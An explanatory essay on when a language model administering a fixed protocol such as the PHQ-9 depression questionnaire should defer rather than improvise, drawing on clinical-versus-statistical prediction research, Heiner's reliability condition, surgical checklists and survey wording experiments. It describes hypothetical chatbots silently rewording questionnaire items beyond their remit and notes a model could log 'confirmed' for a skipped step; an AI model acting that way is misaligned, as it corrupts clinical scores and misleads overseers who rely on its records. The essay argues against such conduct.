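# When a capable AI model should follow a fixed protocol instead of its own judgment

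## What does it mean for a model to hand control to a protocol?

Language models now carry out many tasks that already have a written procedure, such as a clinic's depression questionnaire, a survey firm's interview script, or a company's numbered steps for handling a refund. A capable model can follow the procedure exactly, or it can reword, reorder or skip parts when another way seems better for the person it is dealing with. Someone then has to decide whether the written procedure or the model's judgment should take priority.

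Suppose a clinic's chatbot is giving a patient the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. The sixth item covers feeling bad about yourself, or "that you are a failure or have let yourself ...". The patient has just mentioned a divorce, and the model asks a gentler question instead, "Have you been a bit hard on yourself lately?" The patient replies, "I suppose so, sometimes," and the model records a score of 1.

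The gentler question differs from the printed one in three ways, although they sound similar, so nobody knows how this patient would have answered the printed item. It asks about "lately" instead of a period of two weeks. It leaves out the four printed answers, which run from "not at all" to "nearly every day", so the model had to guess which of them "sometimes" stands for. It also asks about being hard on yourself, which is milder than thinking yourself a failure, and some patients would say yes to one and no to the other.

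A *protocol* is a procedure, fixed before the encounter, that settles what the model says or does, in what order, and how it computes the result. The PHQ-9 with its scoring rules is one. *Deference* means that the model carries out the protocol as written where it would have done something else on its own judgment. If a model reads out item 6 as written but would have chosen those words anyway, it has followed the protocol without deferring to it, and an observer learns little about what it will do when its judgment and the protocol conflict. A *departure* is any point at which the model leaves the protocol, by mistake or on purpose. Softening the item is a departure on purpose. In *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (2025), models that gave patients follow-up forms departed by mistake when they skipped questions, repeated others and jumped to the wrong place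 in the form.

### The PHQ-9

*The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) presented nine items that match the nine criteria for major depression in DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of the time. The items cover loss of interest, low mood, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feelings of failure, concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. For each item, respondents mark how often the problem has bothered them over the last two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total runs from 0 to 27. A further question, about how difficult the problems have made work and home life, does not count toward the score.

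The developers' manual, *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, divides the total PHQ-9 score into five severity bands and proposes an action for each.

| Total | Severity | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | None or minimal | None |
| 5–9 | Mild | Watch and wait; repeat the PHQ-9 at follow-up |
| 10–14 | Moderate | Treatment plan; consider counselling, follow-up or medication |
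| 15–19 | Moderately severe | Active treatment with medication, psychotherapy or both |
| 20–27 | Severe | Start medication at once; refer quickly to a specialist if impairment is severe or the response is poor |

In the worked example, a 43-year-old woman complains of fatigue. She marks three items at 1, two at 2 and three at 3, so her total is 3 + 4 + 9 = 16, which is moderately severe.

A total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen for major depression. Kroenke and colleagues tested this cutoff against telephone interviews with 580 patients, conducted within 48 hours by mental health professionals who hadn't seen the scores. The interviewers found major depression in 41 patients, of whom 36 had scored 10 or more. This gives a *sensitivity*, the share of people with the condition whom the test detects, of 88%. Of the other 539 patients, 472 had scored below 10, so the *specificity*,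 the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, was also 88%. Only about a third of the 103 patients who screened positive had major depression, because the condition was rare in the sample. A positive screen is therefore a reason for a proper assessment, not a diagnosis. The accuracy has held up fairly well since. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. In the 47 studies whose reference interviews came closest to ordinary clinical diagnosis, sensitivity and specificity at 10 were both 85%.

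Item 9, about thoughts of being "better off dead or of hurting yourself in some way", needs separate handling, although it counts toward the total like any other item. A patient who marks "several days" there and "not at all" everywhere else scores 1, which is in the lowest band, and would get no action if the clinic went by the table alone. According to the developers' manual, only a clinical interview can determine the actual risk. How a model should respond to such an answer is part of the question of when it should leave the protocol. The developers also publish the PHQ-8, which omits this item and has a maximum score of 24 and the same cut-offs.

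### Reliability, validity, norms and cut-offs

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when the thing measured hasn't changed. Kroenke and colleagues compared the forms that patients filled in at the clinic with the answers they gave by telephone within two days. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84, and their averages were almost equal (5.08 and 5.03). Items meant to measure one condition should also agree with each other. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this agreement, has a maximum of 1 and was 0.89 in the primary care patients.

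A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but wrong. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score in a particular way for a particular use. For example, there is evidence that the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, measures severity: primary care patients in the lowest score band reported that symptoms had disrupted their usual activities on 2.4 days in the past three months, compared with 28.1 days for those in the highest band. A *validated instrument* is a questionnaire, test or interview whose scores studies have shown to support a stated use, so an instrument validated for one use may not be validated for another. The PHQ-9's developers describe its response to changes in a patient's condition as well established, but *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions* (Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues, 2025)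 says that validation for tracking treatment response is missing. A reader could agree with either and still accept the PHQ-9 as a screening tool.

*Norms* show how a person's score compares with other people's. *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9* (Kliem, Sachser and colleagues, 2024) reports scores from a representative sample of 2,519 people in Germany aged 16 and over. About 79% scored 4 or less and about 6% scored 10 or more, so a score of 10 is unusual in the general population. The share scoring 10 or more was higher among people over 75 (about 9%) than among those aged 25 to 34 (about 4%). These comparisons assume that the person being scored answered the same questions as the people in the sample.

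A *cut-off* is the score at which a result counts as positive or moves into the next band. Lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. In the original sample, moving the cut-off from 10 to 9 would have raised sensitivity to 95% and lowered specificity to 84%, while moving it to 15 would have given 68% and 95%. Kroenke and colleagues chose 5, 10, 15 and 20 partly because clinicians can remember them, and Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer the cut-off that maximises combined sensitivity and specificity. The number 10 is therefore to some extent a convention, but that doesn't mean each user may pick a new one. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that the "optimal" cut-off in single studies ranged from 3 to 18. The median study had only 28 people with major depression, so much of that spread is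 probably noise. A model that treats a score of 9 as positive because the patient sounded worse is similarly choosing a new cut-off, but from a sample of one, and the published accuracy figures no longer describe its results.

### What a model can hand over

A protocol like the PHQ-9 covers several decisions, and a designer can require the model to follow the protocol on some of them and let it use its own judgment on the rest.

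The opening scene involves *wording*. In *verbatim administration*, the model presents each item with its exact published wording, order and answer options; a *paraphrase* rewords the item but tries to keep its meaning. *Order* is separate, since a model can keep every word and still ask the self-harm item early because the patient has just mentioned death. *Branching* determines which questions the model asks. Some clinics begin with only the first two items, a screener called the PHQ-2, and the developers' rule is that a score of 3 or more should lead to the full questionnaire. A model that stops after two items because the patient seems cheerful is using its own judgment instead of that rule.

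*Interpretation* turns what a person says into one of the permitted answers. The respondent does this on a paper form, but in a conversation someone else may have to, and it can be difficult. If a questionnaire covers two weeks, "I barely slept from Monday to Thursday" is "several days" if the other week was fine and may be "more than half the days" if it was not. In the most extreme case, the model does all of the interpreting. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes a study in which models filled in the PHQ-8 for participants using interview transcripts. One prompt restricted the model to what the participant explicitly reported, and another invited it to use tone, word choice and what the participant avoided talking about. The study concluded that the ratings reflected the rater more than the patient.

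*Scoring* is the arithmetic that follows. It requires no judgment, but a designer can still leave it to the model. One prompt in that study asked for a total from 0 to 24 without asking for the separate items. The *action* comes last. A model can correctly arrive at a score of 12, which calls for a treatment plan in the developers' table, and then tell the patient that things seem to be going reasonably well.

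Real systems mix these. HopeBot, a voice chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had to begin the PHQ-9 within 20 turns and gave the items in order. Its designers described the scoring rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) but left the model to sort free answers into the four options, ask again when an answer was ambiguous, and work out the severity band. In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), 132 adults in Britain and China filled in the ordinary form and then went through the questionnaire with the chatbot. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect agreement), but only 45% of participants got the same total both times. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the model's interpretations, because people who fill in a paper form twice do not always get the same total either, and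 the study had no comparison group that filled in the form twice.

Designers of procedures for human interviewers have long made the same kind of division. Psychiatric researchers use *fully structured* interviews, which a lay person can read out without clinical judgment, and *semi-structured* ones, which let a trained clinician probe. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, detects 85% of cases at a cut-off of 10 when semi-structured interviews are the reference standard, but only 64% when fully structured ones are. Negeri and colleagues attribute the gap to a substantial number of false diagnoses from the fully structured interviews. If they are right, the more rigid procedure was the less accurate standard here, and a designer should not assume that giving a protocol full control is the safe choice.

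### Three reasons to fix a procedure

People fix procedures for different reasons, and the reason determines which arguments can justify a change.

One reason is that results must be comparable. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, two large funders of medical research, require versions of the PHQ so that researchers can combine data across projects. This reason can still hold when an instrument turns out to be flawed. Panayiotou and colleagues asked 503 people from the general population and 342 with medium to high depression how they had read the instructions. Only 21% and 12%, respectively, said that they had answered by how often the problems bothered them, as the instructions ask. Most of the rest had gone by how often the symptoms occurred, or by a mixture of the two. A model that explained the instruction properly might well get a more accurate answer from the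 patient, but the score would no longer be comparable with earlier ones. In a randomised trial summarised in epocrates' *A single emphasized word changed PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores* (2026), stressing and explaining the word "bothered" lowered PHQ-9 totals by about 2.6 points.

Another reason is that *the tested version is the one known to work*. For example, professional translators produced many translations of the PHQ-9 by an internationally accepted method, and the developers consider most of them linguistically sound. But they warn that few have been compared with an independent psychiatric interview, as the English original was. If the evidence for the original does not automatically apply to a careful translation, it applies even less to a paraphrase that a model composes mid-conversation. Fixing the new wording in advance does not solve this by itself. *Adapted PHQ-9 & GAD-7 Questionnaires*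 (2024) is a plain-language edition for psychology services, which explains that one questionnaire measures "how sad people feel". A model could follow that edition as strictly as the original, and the user would still need separate evidence that a score of 10 means the same on both.

The remaining reason is *authority*, which applies when a law, a licence or an employer requires the procedure. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the US Supreme Court required police to warn suspects in custody of their rights to silence and a lawyer before questioning them. Courts accept any wording that conveys those rights, but many police departments print the warning on a card and have officers read from it. An officer may be right that the card is cold and hard to follow, but has no authority to rewrite it.

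The requirements for changing a protocol's wording depend on why the wording is fixed. If it is fixed because it was tested, a good study of the new version is enough. If it is fixed to keep scores comparable, everyone also has to switch together, or someone has to work out how to convert between old and new scores. If it is fixed by an authority, the proposal has to go to whoever made the rule. The clinic's softened item 6 might be harmless if the chatbot were only making conversation and no one kept the score. But once a doctor reads a total of 10 as a positive screen, the clinic is relying on evidence from the printed items, and once it compares the patient's total with last month's, both totals need to come from the same questions.

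## Why can a fixed rule do better than a capable judge?

Simple formulas have usually predicted outcomes as well as experts, and often better. Psychologists have compared the two for more than seventy years, on questions like whether a parolee will reoffend or a student will pass a course. The results are surprising because an expert can consider more information than a formula uses. The PHQ-9, for example, covers nine symptoms, and a capable judge can consider those symptoms along with everything else about the patient.

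A model that departs from a protocol is predicting that doing so will produce a better result than following it. This research shows how such predictions tend to turn out when well-informed people make them, although choosing how to ask a patient a question is not quite the same as predicting an outcome.

### Experts against formulas

Paul Meehl made this question central to applied psychology with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In Meehl's informal "clinical" method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a view. The "mechanical" method puts the facts through a fixed procedure such as an equation. The two methods differ in how they combine the facts, regardless of who collected them (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction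 Procedures*). The facts can even include human judgments, such as an interviewer's ratings. So a model could interpret what a patient means by "sometimes" and still use a formula to combine that interpretation with the other facts.

In 1954, Meehl reviewed between 16 and 20 studies, and the statistical method roughly equalled or beat the clinicians in all but one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the standard summary of the later evidence, is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians'. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. In a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954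 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies in which clinicians did better lower, at no more than 5%.

A 10% advantage is modest, and the number of ties may surprise readers who have heard that "algorithms beat experts." But even a tie favors the equation, because an expert costs more and can't show exactly how they reached their answer. The clinicians' experience made little difference. They did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which is a bad sign for a chatbot meant to improve on a questionnaire by talking to the patient. Grove and Meehl attributed the few studies the clinicians won partly to chance and partly to the clinicians having information that the formula lacked.

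Some clinicians objected that comparing formulas with clinical judgment was artificial, since a sensible practitioner would use both. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits Meehl with showing that the problem was real. Someone has to choose between the two methods when they disagree. If the formula supports parole and the clinician opposes it, the prisoner can't be both released and kept in prison. A model faces the same choice whenever its judgment and the protocol conflict.

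### The advantage of being consistent

A formula has an advantage over an expert, even without any extra knowledge, because it always gives the same answer for the same facts. People's answers vary, which makes them less accurate even when their beliefs are correct.

Suppose a clinician's rating of a patient, *J*, is made up of two parts. One part, *M*, is the rating that the clinician would give these facts on average. The other is random variation from one occasion to the next, due to tiredness, the previous patient or nothing in particular. If the random part is unrelated to the outcome *Y*, then

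correlation of *J* with *Y* = correlation of *M* with *Y* × √(variance of *M* ÷ variance of *J*)

Suppose a clinician's average view correlates with the outcome at 0.50 and accounts for 64% of the variance in the clinician's ratings. The actual ratings then correlate with the outcome at only 0.40 (0.50 × √0.64). Inconsistency has reduced the clinician's accuracy by a fifth, even if none of the clinician's beliefs are mistaken.

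A formula copied from an expert can therefore be more accurate than the expert. Lewis Goldberg tested this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), using 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test profiles whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple equation to each clinician's judgments alone, and the equations were generally a little more accurate than the clinicians.

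Language models can be inconsistent in the same way. In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* (2024), Heston and Lewis had GPT-4 rate the risk of simulated patients and compared its ratings with two standard scores for chest pain, TIMI and HEART. GPT-4's ratings correlated highly with both scores (0.90 and 0.93), but among patients with the same TIMI or HEART score, it gave a different risk rating 45% to 48% of the time. An average over many patients would hide this inconsistency, and an individual patient could not notice it.

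This assumes that the variation is random. Sometimes the expert's rating changes because the expert has noticed something important that the formula leaves out. In those cases, ignoring the change loses information.

### The broken leg

In Meehl's example, a formula predicts from a person's habits that they will go to the movies tonight, but the clinician knows that the person has just broken a leg. The clinician should overrule the formula because it doesn't account for the injury.

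The broken-leg example is easy to accept, and people have used it to defend many overrides that don't resemble it. The encyclopaedia article *Paul E. Meehl* explains that the broken leg is objective evidence, that the clinician can establish it with high accuracy, and that it is highly correlated with staying at home. The formula also leaves it out. Meehl's point was that mental health professionals rarely have evidence this clear, so they can rarely justify setting a valid prediction aside.

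Judges think they see so many broken legs partly because every case is unusual in some respect. A clinician who knows a patient well can always find something the formula leaves out, and it's easy to build a story in which that detail changes everything. Even if the story is true, the detail has to change the outcome by enough to outweigh all the cases in which a similar story was false. Judges also seldom find out whether they were right to overrule the formula. A clinician who overrules it to keep a patient in hospital never learns how the patient would have fared at home.

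The patient in the chatbot example had just mentioned a divorce. This resembles a broken leg in that the model can be certain of it and the questionnaire doesn't ask about it. But the model has no evidence that recently divorced people answer the sixth item less accurately as printed than in a gentler wording. A language model reads the whole conversation and can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so it will find many apparent exceptions like this one.

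### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Most of the studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed compared a judge with a formula. A designer deciding how much freedom to give a model faces a slightly different problem, because the model would see the protocol and could choose when to overrule it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied people in the model's position.

Their data came from 15 firms that hired workers for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. They encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they liked. Keeping workers was the firms' main difficulty. The median hire left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. The economists therefore measured the quality of a hire mostly by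 how long the person stayed.

Locations adopted the test at different times, so the economists could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, even though managers were free to ignore the results, so the test evidently contained useful information.

The economists then looked at what happened when managers ignored it. They counted an "exception" each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red one over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions their applicant pools allowed, and some made many more than others. A manager might make exceptions because of private knowledge, such as how well an applicant interviewed, or because of bias or a mistaken belief. If private knowledge were the only reason, the managers who made the most exceptions should have had the best hires, because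 they would have known the most.

Managers who made more exceptions to the hiring test had worse results. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed for 6% to 7% less time, even compared with those hired by other managers at the same location. The test also helped less at locations where managers made more exceptions.

Hoffman and colleagues tested several other possible explanations for this. One was that the green applicants in some pools were unusually weak and the managers could tell. The economists looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and the firm had then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although that estimate is noisy. The difference was clearer for the reds hired as exceptions. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than those reds,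 and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Another possible explanation was that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers. The economists found no sign of this in the six firms that recorded output per hour.

The study didn't randomly assign managers more or less discretion. The data also left out job offers, so some apparent exceptions must be cases where green applicants had turned the job down. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely but still possible.

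It's also uncertain how widely the finding applies. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's private impressions to be more useful in skilled and complex work. They also note that the managers in their data generally did not supervise the people they hired, and so had little chance to correct mistaken beliefs. A clinic's chatbot is in a similar position because it seldom learns what happened to a patient. The result is also an average, so some of the exceptions were surely right. The economists mention limiting the number of exceptions as a compromise between full discretion and none.

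### Heiner's reliability condition

The economist Ronald Heiner argued in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983) that people follow rules because they can't reliably tell which situation they are in or which action suits it. His account of how good an agent's judgment must be before discretion works better than a rule applies to any agent and any rule. An agent can do better without an option that would help in some situations, if it would too often take that option in the wrong ones.

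For a model following a protocol, the option is to depart. Let

- *p* be the share of cases in which departing is right,
- *r* the chance that the model departs when departing is right,
- *w* the chance that it departs when departing is wrong,
- *g* the gain from a right departure, compared with following the protocol,
- *l* the loss from a wrong one.

In a share *p* of cases departing is right, and the model does so with probability *r*, so right departures bring an average gain of *p* × *r* × *g* per case. In the remaining share, 1 − *p*, departing is wrong, and wrong departures cost an average of (1 − *p*) × *w* × *l*. Allowing the model to depart pays if the gain is larger than the cost:

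*p r g* > (1 − *p*) *w l*

Dividing both sides by *p g w* gives Heiner's reliability condition:

*r* / *w* > (*l* / *g*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The left side measures how much more likely the judge is to depart from the rule when it should than when it shouldn't. The right side depends only on the situation. It rises when wrong departures do more harm and when situations that call for departing are rarer. Heiner used this to explain why people's habits leave out actions that would help only in unusual conditions.

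Take an invented example. Departing is right in 2% of cases, a right departure gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. The threshold is (5 / 10) × (0.98 / 0.02) = 0.5 × 49 = 24.5. One model catches 90% of the cases that call for a departure and departs wrongly in 5% of the others. Its ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, so it should keep to the rule. A second model catches the same 90% but departs wrongly in only 3% of the others. Its ratio is 30, so it should be free to depart. Over 1,000 cases, their results look like this:

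| | Never departs | *w* = 0.05 | *w* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right departures, out of 20 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong departures, out of 980 | 0 | 49 | about 29 |
| Points gained | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Points lost | 0 | 245 | 147 |
| Net result | 0 | −65 | +33 |
| Cases handled correctly | 980 | 949 | about 969 |

The first model is a good judge by most standards. It would get 92.5% of cases right on a test in which half the cases called for a departure from the rule. In use, however, there are 49 ordinary cases for every exceptional one, so the model's small error rate on ordinary cases produces more mistakes than the rule makes by missing every exception. A test set with a much higher share of exceptions than the model meets in use will therefore make discretion look better than it is.

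Even if this model caught every exception, its ratio would rise only to 20, which is still too low to justify letting it depart from the protocol. Reducing its wrong departures from 5% to about 3.6% would be enough. So a designer who wants to give a model some freedom should mostly work on reducing wrong departures. These errors are also harder to notice, since an unnecessary departure can look thoughtful in a transcript.

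The second model handles fewer cases correctly than the fixed rule does, but its departures from the rule are still worthwhile overall because, in this example, a right departure gains twice what a wrong one loses. A departure is worth making if the chance that it is right exceeds *l* / (*g* + *l*), which here is one in three. About 27% of the first model's departures are right, compared with about 38% of the second's. A judge who knew exactly how likely each departure was to be right, and made only those above one in three, would always meet Heiner's condition. A judge who fails it must therefore be overconfident in at least some cases.

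Araki (1990), in *Reliability of Decision Making*, sets out the general form of the theorem from Heiner's later papers. In this form, the theorem applies to each action separately. This helps a designer because a model may meet the condition for one kind of departure and fail it for another. Repeating an item that the patient didn't hear does almost no harm, but rewording an item could change what the score means. If a patient describes a suicide plan in the middle of the questionnaire, the gain from stopping may be enormous. With *g* at 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about 0.25, which any model that does better than chance will clear.

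Designers rarely have the numbers they need to apply this condition. The two error rates have to be estimated from cases where somebody knows what the right course was, and those are hard to collect. The loss is also hard to estimate. If a softened question makes a patient's score incomparable with last month's, the harm falls on a doctor who reads the chart later, and it's not obvious how many points it should count for. Someone who gives a model discretion without these numbers is assuming that they fall on the side of the threshold where discretion does better.

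### Checklists in surgery

Unlike a formula, which only produces an answer, a protocol consists of steps that someone has to carry out. The best-known evidence on whether fixed steps help skilled people comes from surgery and is mixed.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item checklist at hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. The operating team paused at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient had received antibiotics. Deaths fell from 1.5% of the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 0.8% of the 3,955 studied after it, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

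A surgeon would already know every item on the checklist. If the checklist caused the improvement, it did so by getting people to do reliably what they knew they should do, which is close to the argument from consistency. But the study had no control group, so the improvement could also have come from the teams knowing that researchers were watching them, or from other changes at the hospitals during the study.

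A much larger study followed the adoption of surgical checklists in Ontario. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the adjusted risk of complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, so the study doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit in Ontario, but it makes an effect as large as the one in the eight cities very unlikely there.

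One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, because their death rate was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached with the checklist. Another is that the eight-city study overstated the effect. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and leading figure in patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the most likely reason was that many teams had not really used the checklist. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is busy with something else.

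Leape's explanation is plausible, but anyone can use it to dismiss any disappointing result about any protocol. It would be more convincing with direct observation of what the Ontario teams did. Designers of AI systems face a practical difficulty because a record of completed steps doesn't prove that the steps took place, and a language model can write "confirmed" for a skipped step even more easily than a nurse can tick a box.

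### What greater capability changes

Heiner's argument that agents need rules because they make too many mistakes seems to weaken as agents improve. Langlois (1998), in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, objects that on Heiner's account, more competent agents would behave in a less rule-like way and do better for it. The criticism is right as far as accuracy goes. Nothing in the reliability condition favours rules as such, and a model with a high enough reliability ratio should depart from the protocol.

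*Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with two standard risk scores, using data on 47,468 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. It measured how often each method gave a higher risk to someone who went on to develop heart disease than to someone who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.725, about the same as the two risk scores, which got 0.728 and 0.733. That is impressive for a model that nobody had trained for the task. But *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks than locally trained machine learning models* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that conventional statistical models trained on local hospital records predicted substantially better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gave more realistic probabilities.

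GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The strongest could plausibly beat the older risk scores. But a model that is more accurate than a formula on average can still overrule it in the wrong cases, and only a test of those cases would show whether it does.

Even a very capable model is also limited by the signals it acts on, which in Araki's account have a reliability of their own. Suppose a clue, such as a patient's hesitation, is present in 90% of the cases that call for a departure and 5% of the others. A model that reads the clue perfectly and departs exactly when it is present has a ratio of 18, below the 24.5 needed in the example above. A better model can look for more clues or ask the patient another question, but it can't get a ratio above 18 from this clue alone.

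The other reasons for fixing a procedure, most clearly comparability, depend much less on how good the judge is. Even if a model finds a better way to ask each patient about feelings of failure, the clinic can't compare the new scores with those from the printed question. The clinic will also replace the model from time to time, and the new one will improvise differently. Scores could then shift across the whole clinic on the day of an upgrade, even though the patients haven't changed.

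Auditing a model's judgment may get harder as the model improves. A supervisor can check whether a chatbot read out item 6 by comparing the transcript with the form, which takes a minute and no expertise. Checking whether a rewording was wise means judging the patient's case afresh, and that check becomes less reliable the more the model's judgment surpasses the supervisor's. Scale is another problem, because a clinician with a mistaken theory about divorced patients affects one practice, while a model with the same theory affects every clinic that uses it. The model's errors also all lean the same way, so they don't average out.

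As with the *Miranda* card, a model's authority to depart from the protocol doesn't depend on its accuracy. But a more capable model can make a better case for changing the protocol to the people who own it. If a model keeps meeting the same kind of broken-leg case, it can report the pattern. The owners can then test an exception and add it to the protocol, so that a model making the exception is following the protocol.

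## Why does the exact wording of a test item matter?

Experiments on survey respondents show that rewording a question often changes it, even when the two versions seem the same. A model could therefore mistake rewording for one of the safest departures from a protocol. In the best-known experiment, from 1941, Donald Rugg put two versions of a question to comparable groups of Americans. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* gives one version as "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other had "forbid" in place of "allow".

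Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so both versions of the question should have found the same share of people opposed. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% would not allow the speeches but only 46% would forbid them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives 75% and 54%, probably because these figures leave out people with no opinion. Changing one verb therefore made a difference of 16 or 21 percentage points, depending on the source. Rugg attributed this to "forbid" making the threat to civil liberties more obvious.

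Later experiments often found a similar gap, but not always. In the 1989 US General Social Survey, 19% of respondents wanted the law to forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% did not want the law to allow them. In another experiment in the same survey, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) pooled the research since 1940 and found a large average effect that varied widely between experiments. Someone writing a new question could therefore guess the direction of the effect, but not its size.

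Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's experiment in 36 samples and reported a much bigger effect than the original, 1.96 standard deviations against 0.65. That is hard to believe, because it implies a gap of around 70 percentage points, so the older experiments are safer evidence. The analysis may have inflated the effect by comparing "yes" answers to the two questions. Those would differ a great deal even if the wording had no effect, since a consistent supporter of free speech says yes to "allow" and no to "forbid".

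In the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested a smaller wording change alongside their own forbid/allow experiments. When asked whether someone should be allowed to speak against churches and religion, 65.8% of Americans said yes, compared with 71.7% when the question asked about allowing "the freedom to speak". Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues repeated this with 23,370 people in 11 countries in *Lack of replication or generalization?* (2022). Adding "freedom" raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but made no significant difference in the other six countries. The effect was larger where people valued freedom more. A rewording that doesn't change answers in one population may therefore change them in another.

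The change in wording hardly affected how the countries compared with each other. Their levels of support under the two wordings correlated at 0.90. Schuman and Presser called this pattern "form-resistant correlation". Many analysts assume it holds, and Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, judge that assumption often reasonable but not always true. The pattern reassures researchers comparing groups that all answered the same version, but it doesn't help a doctor comparing one patient's score with a published cut-off.

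### Intercepts and loadings

The *linear factor model*, a standard model in psychological testing, separates these two kinds of change:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The *trait* is what the item is meant to measure, such as depression, on a scale where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The *intercept* is the average item score of people whose trait level is 0. The *loading* is how many points the score rises for each extra unit of the trait. The *error* is everything else that affects the answer, and it averages to zero.

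A paraphrase can change the intercept, the loading or both. Suppose a printed item has an intercept of 0.8 and a loading of 0.6. One paraphrase is easier to agree with, which raises the intercept to 1.2. Another is vaguer, which halves the loading to 0.3. These numbers are invented, but they show how differently the two paraphrases behave:

| Trait level | Printed item | Easier paraphrase | Vaguer paraphrase |
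|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The easier paraphrase adds 0.4 points to everyone's score, so people stay in the same order and the item's correlations with other things don't change. The vaguer paraphrase lowers the scores of the most depressed people and raises those of the least depressed. The average stays at 0.8, so a clinic that compared only averages wouldn't notice. Asking patients whether they are "self-critical" instead of whether they feel like a failure might have this effect, because plenty of people who aren't depressed are self-critical.

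The model only approximates the PHQ-9, because answers to each item are whole numbers from 0 to 3 and a patient who already scores 3 can't score higher.

*Measurement invariance* holds between two versions of a questionnaire if people with the same level of the trait have the same expected item scores on both. In this model, each item must have the same intercept and the same loading in both versions. If only the loadings match, researchers can compare correlations across versions. To compare averages, or to use one version's cut-off with the other, they also need matching intercepts.

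A high correlation between an original and a paraphrase doesn't justify keeping the old cut-off. If the paraphrase raised every patient's total by the same amount, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Anyone testing a paraphrase, whether a person or a model wrote it, also has to check whether the scores have moved up or down.

Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, draws a similar distinction for questions worded with "forbid" and "allow". Both wordings measure the underlying attitude equally validly, but the wording changes how people translate that attitude into an answer, which resembles a difference in intercepts. Answers to "allow" questions also have less well-defined meanings, so those questions measure the attitude less consistently.

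### Three reworded items and a cut-off

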